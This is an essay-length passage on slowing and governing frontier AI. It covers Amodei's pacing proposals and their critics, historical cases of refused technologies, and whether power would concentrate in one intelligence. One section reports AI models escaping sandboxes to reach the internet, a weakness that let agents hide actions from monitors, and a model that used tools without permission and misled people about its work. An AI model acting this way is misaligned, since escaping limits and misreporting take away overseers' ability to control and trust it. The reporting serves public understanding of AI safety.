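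Amodei, who expects AI to cure most diseases, has become the most prominent developer to ask for a slower pace. In a January 2026 essay that also called for intervention, he described the arrival of superhuman AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His company, Anthropic, states in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, "is not inevitable". The two claims are consistent, since powerful AI might arrive with or without people involved in building each generation.

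In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now than in 2023, when calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had.

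His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, but the first makes the others more believable because it lets rivals verify that a company has slowed down.

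At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block it. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A qualified agency could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match, although Amodei doesn't propose numbers for those levels.

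The remaining principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Suppose a model takes six months to build its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into a year, just as infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time in Heylighen's population model. A 90-day wait at each step would limit a year to about four generations, and a 60-day wait would limit it to six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself is a weak limit, since it allows 26.

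The rule controls the number of generations but not the size of each jump. A company might also release many small improvements, none large enough to count as "much more capable". An agency would have to decide where that line falls while knowing far less about the models than the companies do.

Critics have focused on whether anyone could enforce all this. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supported most of the principles but asked who would audit the risk reports and what would happen to a company that followed only the letter of the rules. He also thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original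 date. The blogger accepts that there was probably some delay, since Anthropic disclosed one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

The voluntary part has gone better than the political part. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators, and the White House accord of September recommended similar steps to other companies. But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made that reading easy, since he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

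### Wright's moral test

Wright agrees with Amodei about slowing down but disagrees with him about China. When companies complain that a regulation would delay them, he replies that the delay is "a feature, not a bug". But in his conversation with Rozenshtein, he argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous however careful the leader is. If two nuclear powers both believe, even wrongly, that superintelligence will give its owner total dominance, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before the other finishes.

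He adds that no country can protect itself alone from an engineered virus or a hacking program that copies itself across borders. Each would need to know that others were not developing certain systems, and he expects this to be harder to check than nuclear weapons were. Besides formal inspections, he therefore wants "organic transparency", the knowledge countries pick up about each other through trade, travel and reasonably friendly relations.

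Wright calls for moral and cognitive self-correction because he thinks natural selection left people with a tendency to find their own side right and the other side wrong. His remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to somebody else without necessarily sympathising or agreeing. He practises mindfulness meditation for this purpose but doesn't think it is the only way. As an exercise, he imagines a Martian deciding which country should not dominate AI. By his account, China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so on average at least once per president. He would prefer a balance in which neither country is far ahead, so he isn't recommending Chinese dominance.

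The *Global Times* reaction is some evidence for his diagnosis, since a proposal that looked prudent in San Francisco looked like containment in Beijing. But empathy has limits as a remedy, because two governments can understand each other perfectly and still both want to win. It also tends to develop over generations, and Amodei is worried about the next year. Wright's own account of arms control suggests that inspections would have to come before friendlier relations.

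Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* calls Wright's book a manifesto for "moving slowly and repairing things". It praises his faith in humanity but argues for more resistance to AI and less accommodation.

### The encyclical

The Vatican presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, in May 2026. *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’* (Leo XIV, 2026), The Tablet's selection from the text, presents a choice between two biblical building projects. People at Babel tried to reach heaven with one tower and one language, while the people of Jerusalem rebuilt their city walls together. Leo warns against "a uniformity that neutralises differences" and against the idea that a digital language can translate everything about a person into data.

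His argument starts from human dignity, which in his view doesn't depend on how intelligent or productive someone is. If that is right, a machine that surpasses people at every task gains no right to rule them. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning free it from military and commercial competition and from monopoly control. He asks for legal rules, independent oversight, international cooperation and sometimes a slower pace. Without these measures, he says, whoever controls the data and the computing power will present change as "necessary and inevitable".

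Like Teilhard, Leo thinks history is moving towards Christ. But he believes only God, not technology, can bring this about, and he describes the wish to escape all human weakness as a yearning for something machines can't provide. Readers who don't share his faith can still accept the point about dignity. They have less reason to accept his claim that computers can never have a conscience or feel joy, because he gives little argument for it in these passages.

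### Whether to build it at all, and who decides

Supporters of steering agree only about the next few years. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The signatories of the 2025 statement want a ban that could be lifted. Buterin would prefer people to become superintelligent themselves by gradually merging with their tools. Bostrom has long thought that a well-controlled superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, so for him steering is mostly about building it well.

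Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. The first argument would no longer apply if every country stopped together. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause, and suspects that he would not. If that suspicion is right, the main disagreement is over whether careful work can make a superintelligence safe enough. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that careful work was not enough, but the companies making that judgement also stand to profit from continuing.

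They also disagree about who should decide. Amodei gives the main role to expert agencies that supervise companies, while the signatories give the public something like a veto. Leo wants broad participation and complains that private firms now have more power over innovation than many governments. Public support and expert judgement could easily conflict. Voters might approve a system because it promised a cure for cancer, even if most researchers thought it unsafe, or reject one that most researchers thought harmless.

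### Who would hold the brake

Anyone powerful enough to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere could use that power for many other purposes. The investor Peter Thiel puts this objection in religious terms. In an interview with *The New York Times* in June 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk and offering regulation as the answer. He thinks people worry too much about the catastrophe and too little about the world state that would promise to prevent it. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, so the worry is odd coming from him, but that doesn't affect the argument.

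It doesn't depend on theology either. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology ever made mass destruction cheap and easy, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He was exploring what such a world would require, not campaigning for these measures, but his conclusion is close to what Thiel fears. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a more practical version of the complaint about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch.

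Wright says that centralised power is always risky, especially at the global level, because a totalitarian world state would have no rival to challenge it. He therefore distinguishes world government, which suggests a single central authority, from global governance, in which nations make rules together and keep a say in them. He would keep global governance as decentralised as possible and have no more of it than the technology requires. Some of it would involve only the United States and China.

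The distinction is real, since international aviation rules work without a world government. But airlines want those rules, because planes following different ones could collide. A country that thought it could win the race to superintelligence might want to break the rules, and an agreement with no power over that country would fail when it was needed most. Wright's final phrase, "no more than necessary," could also allow intrusive control if preventing a superintelligence turned out to require it.

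The amount of power needed to steer technology depends mainly on what people are trying to steer. A government can subsidise vaccines or safer software without controlling anyone abroad. Slowing a handful of companies takes ordinary regulation and a treaty. A permanent ban takes much more power, and the amount needed grows over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and that trend continued, it would need about 550 after five years and only 24 after eight. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from the electricity it uses, but 24 chips fit in a cupboard. A ban that also stopped research into efficiency would slow this trend, but it would require policing what people may study. Thiel's objection therefore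 applies much more to a permanent ban than to Buterin's air filters.

Refusing to steer technology could also concentrate power. The winner of an unrestricted race to superintelligence might have more power than any regulator has ever had, if they kept control of the machine. If they lost control, the machine itself might have that power.

In January 2025 Buterin proposed a way to pause AI computing that would be hard to abuse. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could keep them all running or stop them all, but could not shut down only a rival's. He meant this for a pause of a year or two in an emergency. The design would remove much of the temptation to use a pause against rivals, although a government that had secretly built chips without the lock would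 have a strong reason to call for one.

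## Whether societies have refused or redirected technologies

A ban on superintelligence, a speed limit or a lock on chips can work only if people can hold back a technology that somebody badly wants. Many people in the industry have doubted that this is possible. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes Altman telling *The New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb. Obsolete argues in response that technology comes from human choices, and that people have changed the forces behind those choices before.

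### What counts as a refusal

A case counts against inevitability only if the technology was feasible, or nearly so, somebody expected to gain from it, and people then chose to abandon it, delay it or change its form. Most failed technologies don't meet these conditions because they didn't sell. AT&T launched a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, and hardly anyone subscribed.

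AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. A company that stopped because it feared being destroyed by its own machine would not qualify, though many people hope companies will stop for that reason. The strictness is still useful because self-preservation is easy to explain. It is much harder to stop a developer who doesn't believe in the danger, and AI Impacts includes such cases in its question.

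Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has the longest list of candidates. He has put it at about 160 cases, many of which still need analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, the radioactive "death dust" that America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

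He thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget cancelled projects. When a government gives up a technology, later observers may also decide that it could never have worked, even if officials at the time thought it would.

But a list like this can also overcount refusals, because some of its delays were not choices. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it before 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the electric car's early failure to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but touring needs range, which the batteries of the time couldn't provide.

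Nobody has a matching list of the temptations that people gave in to, so the collection can show that refusal happens and what helped it, but not how likely it is. A total of 160 refusals would be 80% of 200 temptations but less than 1% of 20,000.

### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

Supersonic airliners seem at first to be a technology that societies refused. Protesters objected to sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's design. Two years later, American regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France ever bought it.

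The Soviet Union provides a rough check on how much the objections mattered, because no ban stopped its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, from flying overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978, after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight. Concorde was more reliable, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The American ban shrank Concorde's market, but the aircraft would probably have struggled anyway, so this is mostly a case of an unprofitable technology. In June 2025 Trump ordered regulators to replace the ban with a noise standard, which would allow aircraft to fly faster than sound over land if they were quiet enough.

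Austria's rejection of nuclear power is a much clearer case. The country had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on, and 50.5% voted no. Parliament then banned nuclear power generation, and the plant has never produced electricity. The technology worked, the utilities wanted it, and the money was already spent. No Austrian company has broken the ban, since nobody can run a power station in secret.

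Other countries were less consistent. Swedish politicians responded to a referendum in 1980 by promising to close every reactor by 2010, but six are still running and the government now wants more. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, extended the deadline, and then cancelled the extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In the United States, rising costs and slower growth in demand had nearly ended new orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Opponents of nuclear power helped raise those costs by demanding stricter rules, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in orders was a choice.

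Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that all these countries had other ways to make electricity, and Austria could also import some from neighbours with reactors. Austria's refusal has lasted 48 years because Austrians gave up fairly little, and because a reactor in France did not stop them from doing without one. The refusal also did not stop other countries from using nuclear power. World nuclear output reached a record in 2024, even though nuclear power's share of the world's electricity had fallen by nearly half since the 1990s.

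### Cloned and edited babies

The announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 made human cloning look possible. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for it, and many countries later passed laws against cloning a baby. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but only 84 countries voted for it. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans cloning a baby. In 2002 a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have produced a cloned girl called Eve, but neither it nor anyone else has ever proved that a baby was cloned.

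Some people would probably pay for a cloned child. Pet owners already pay about $50,000 for a cloned dog, and polo players ride cloned horses. But Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from foetal cells in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two live births. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children. Infertile couples also have better options. So the law, medical ethics and weak demand all discourage human cloning, and nobody can say which matters most.

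The record also can't show that the refusal is permanent. If there had been a 10% chance each year that somebody would clone a baby, the chance of 29 years without one would have been 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the real risk was probably lower. But a risk of 1% a year is consistent with the record, since it gives a 75% chance of no clone in 29 years. Over a century, the same risk gives a 63% chance that somebody succeeds.

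Researchers have already broken the equivalent rule on heritable genome editing, changing an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risks for very little medical benefit.

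Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed policies around the world and found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted them.

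The punishment seems to have worked, since nobody has announced another edited baby. But He Jiankui publicised the births himself because he wanted recognition, and a scientist who wanted secrecy might have escaped notice for years. Interest in embryo editing also continues. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so restraint will be harder to maintain if editing ever offers healthy parents a taller or cleverer child.

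### Biological weapons and mirror life

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that continued research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promised not to develop or stockpile such weapons, but they appointed no inspectors to check compliance.

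The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and broke it almost immediately. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines as a cover for weapons work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox and anthrax for use in war. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

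The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence. The Soviet Union signed it, suspected that the United States was cheating, and cheated on a huge scale for most of two decades. The United States complied partly because it thought the weapons were of little use to it. The treaty still had some value. No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War, and most governments would now be ashamed to admit having them. But a taboo on use would do little to control superintelligence if building it is itself dangerous.

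In the newest case, 38 scientists writing in *Science* in December 2024 asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists warned that viruses and many predators might be unable to attack such a bacterium and that immune systems might fail to detect it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops. They judged that it was at least ten years away.

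Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal, which was a personal sacrifice. Everyone else gives up little, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living mirror cell, and the scientists didn't object to that. Their call hasn't really been tested, because no laboratory can make a mirror cell yet. It does show that restraint is much easier before there are products, investors and employees to protect.

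### What AI companies stopped in 2026

AI companies had all of these by 2026, and two of the leading ones still held some work back.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Anthropic's Mythos | February | Anthropic released it in June |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | September | OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November |
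| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | November | Due to start in January, or later if safety work falls short |

OpenAI paused training of its frontier models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs.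 OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a refusal, because OpenAI withheld a product that already had a launch month. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, but in tests it sometimes went too far. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and that it was more prone than earlier models to mislead people about what it had done. But OpenAI may train later models on the same base, so it gave up only one version of the technology. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected a delay.

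Anthropic's postponement was different because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that describes six weeks as "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on the post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

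Amodei's comparison also suggests a limit to voluntary restraint. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals and they don't slow down too, it loses half its lead by pausing for six weeks and the rest by doing so again. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

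Critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before it sold shares to the public. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, though they clearly didn't panic. Holding back Mythos was a more serious sacrifice. Amodei has said that it probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

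Amodei and OpenAI have slowed down only briefly, and the delay was small compared with the acceleration around it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks of work would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in twelve months as it did in the previous year.

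Nobody forced any of these companies to stop. Trump said in September that the United States would not slow down, and the accord his government signed with AI companies that month was voluntary. The government also set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may keep an accident from leading to war, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a training run.

### From pauses to limits

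OpenAI has moved far from Altman's remark of 2019 and now discusses limits on AI as well as pauses. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improved. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

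OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the result is fairly hard to fake if the test text stays secret. But two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently after their makers train them further and give them tools, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss much of what made GPT-6.1 Astra worrying.

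The more immediate change is in how models are trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to train its leading models without live internet access and to ask for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour before a model moves to the next stage. This resembles replacing a ban on supersonic flight with a limit on noise, in that the company keeps the product it wants and the people around it face less danger. OpenAI's own tests showed that the barrier between its models and the internet can leak, so it will need continual repair.

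### Chips and power

AI is harder to refuse than the earlier technologies. Maas lists features that seem to have helped people give up technologies: a long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. American polls suggest that the public dislikes superintelligence, but companies can sell every step towards it. An AI company that stopped improving its models would soon start losing customers, whereas a laboratory that gave up mirror life lost a research project.

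AI is also easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. He Jiankui's breach affected three children and any descendants they have, but a thief who stole a dangerous model's weights could run it in many places at once, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

Training a leading AI model, however, takes far more equipment than cloning a baby or growing anthrax. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need. A cluster of 100,000 of the AI chips in use in 2024 draws about 140 megawatts with its cooling, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. It also needs grid connections, transformers and large buildings, all of which inspectors or satellites can find. The nearest precedent is enriched uranium, which was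 scarce and hard to make, and which inspectors could count. By contrast, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, could hide in drug factories because the same fermenters made vaccines and weapons.

American export controls on AI chips show that a government can limit access to a technology, though not completely, and only while it wants to. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. In December 2025, prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, enough to help a university but only a twentieth of a large cluster. That same month, Trump partly reversed the policy by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China one of the models the smugglers had been dealing in.

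Control over chips is also strongest before a dangerous model exists. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and more efficient training methods keep reducing the number a newcomer would need. Anyone who hopes to hold back AI by restricting chips and power therefore has to secure an agreement while training still takes a large data centre, and has to protect the weights of every model trained before then.

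### Delay, form and permanent refusal

Delay is the easiest kind of restraint to find in the record. In 2026, a few companies paused training without a law requiring it, but no pause was planned to last more than a few months, and each company decided for itself when to resume. People have also often redesigned technologies, usually when the safer version gave buyers most of what they wanted. Both findings count against the Mechanize essay's claim that nobody has much control over technology, but neither rules out a superintelligence eventually arriving.

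The evidence that societies can refuse a technology permanently is much weaker. Austria's ban on nuclear power and the absence of cloned babies have each lasted for decades, but both technologies had good substitutes, and neither refusal depended on stopping every developer. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did depend on that, and it failed for years without most of the world noticing. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to work better than the convention, despite a stronger temptation to break it. It would have one advantage, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it would need inspections from the start, which the convention lacked.

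Maas doesn't think history offers a reliable plan for holding back AI, and he recommends restraint as a backup. That seems right for a permanent ban. A shared delay of several years is more modest and has better odds, because a few companies and two governments could begin one without first agreeing on whether to build a superintelligence. It would still have to last much longer than OpenAI's 11 days, and somebody other than the companies would have to be able to enforce it.

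## Whether the result would be one intelligence or many

An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide delay on AI would be close to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. By contrast, the global brain that Heylighen expects would be spread across people and machines, with nobody in control.

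Bostrom and Heylighen disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom's claim is about who makes the final decisions, while Heylighen's is mostly about where the thinking happens. A singleton need not be one mind. It could be a democratic world republic whose citizens disagreed about nearly everything, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The members of a network also need not share goals. Spammers and the people who write spam filters use the same internet to work against each other.

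| | One final authority | No final authority |
|---|---|---|
| **One mind does most of the thinking** | A superintelligent machine that nobody can challenge | A superintelligent machine that rivals can still resist |
| **Many minds do the thinking** | A democratic world republic | Today's internet; Heylighen's global brain |

Heylighen's global brain could move into the left-hand column. It would be a singleton if it came to direct people, as he expects, and could overrule anyone who refused.

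### What would pull power together

An intelligence explosion is probably the fastest route to a single centre. Mark Zuckerberg describes the danger in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, supposes that an AI system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. A laboratory with 1% of the world's computing would then have more effective computing than everyone else combined.

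Economies of scale have the same effect, but more slowly. Training a leading model is very expensive, but making another copy costs almost nothing. If training costs $10 billion, a company with a billion customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with ten million has to recover $1,000. This favours a few giant suppliers, though not necessarily just one. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares growing systems of AI agents with growing firms, which face diseconomies of scale as well as economies.

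Bostrom also thinks that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, but they might not choose to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building them. Doing so would probably have meant another world war. A superintelligence might give its owner gentler ways to stop a rival, such as disabling the rival's computers, which would make it more tempting to try.

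Governments might create a singleton on purpose. Bostrom lists problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races and a future scramble for resources in space. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could speed up the process. But neither body could overrule a great power. Bostrom also relies on the long trend towards larger societies that Wright describes. That trend is real, but it sometimes reverses. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up.

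### What would keep it apart

Imitation is the main force that favors many intelligences over one. Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, which makes even a two-month lead very valuable. They also hire one another's researchers and can train new models on the answers of existing ones. Open-weight models spread capabilities further, because anyone can download and run them. Rivalry between states also keeps more than one country competing, since neither the United States nor China wants to depend on the other's superintelligence.

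The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt a single centre. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, which no planner can collect. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. A superintelligence with sensors everywhere could collect far more than any planner of Hayek's day, but there would also be far more to know if everyone else had AI systems making plans. His argument counts against central planning more than against a singleton, because a singleton could hold final authority and still leave most decisions to people with local knowledge.

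### Who has led so far

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

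Those are changes between models, and a new model often overtakes one from the same company. According to Epoch AI, the record passed from o1-mini to o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and then o3-pro, and only two of those four changes were between companies. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. The competition is also narrower than these changes suggest, because Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four.

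Open-weight models are not far behind either. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best of them four months behind the closed frontier on average, compared with an earlier estimate of three. The gap was 8 points on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress, and the four-month estimate may understate the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

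So far, no company has come close to a lasting monopoly. But the index ranks only models that somebody has tested and reported, so a laboratory could be much further ahead than public results show. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from general release for months.

### How a short lead could become decisive

Past turnover would also be a poor guide if progress began to feed on itself. Suppose two companies follow the same hyperbolic curve, the kind that Heylighen borrowed from population growth, with one of them four months behind. If the leader's curve reaches infinity in m months, the leader's capability is proportional to 1/m and the follower's to 1/(m + 4). The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of:

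(m + 4)/m = 1 + 4/m

With 40 months to go, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as the follower, which hardly matters. The factor grows to 2 with four months to go, 5 with one month, and about 41 with three days, even though the follower never falls more than four months behind. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same delay would keep the factor constant, and the follower would always have roughly the same chance of catching up.

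The gap would stop growing at some point, but nobody knows how large it would be by then. Rivals might narrow it by imitation, but they would find it much harder to copy a model that its owner used only in-house. Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, which is some evidence that this kind of race had not begun. The evidence is fairly weak because the index ranks models without showing how much more one can do than another, so a ten-point rise near the top could matter far more than one lower down.

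### Whether groups of people think better

Heylighen's forecast depends on connected minds being more intelligent than separate ones. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this should be true of voting. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98%. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 people will be right about 2% of the time. Adding people also helps little if they all make the same error, for example because they have read the same mistaken article.

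Psychologists have looked for something like general intelligence in groups that work together. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five and found that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. According to *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), a single factor explains 43% of the variation, similar to the figure for individuals. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that this factor depended only weakly on the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. Groups did better when their members were good at reading social cues.

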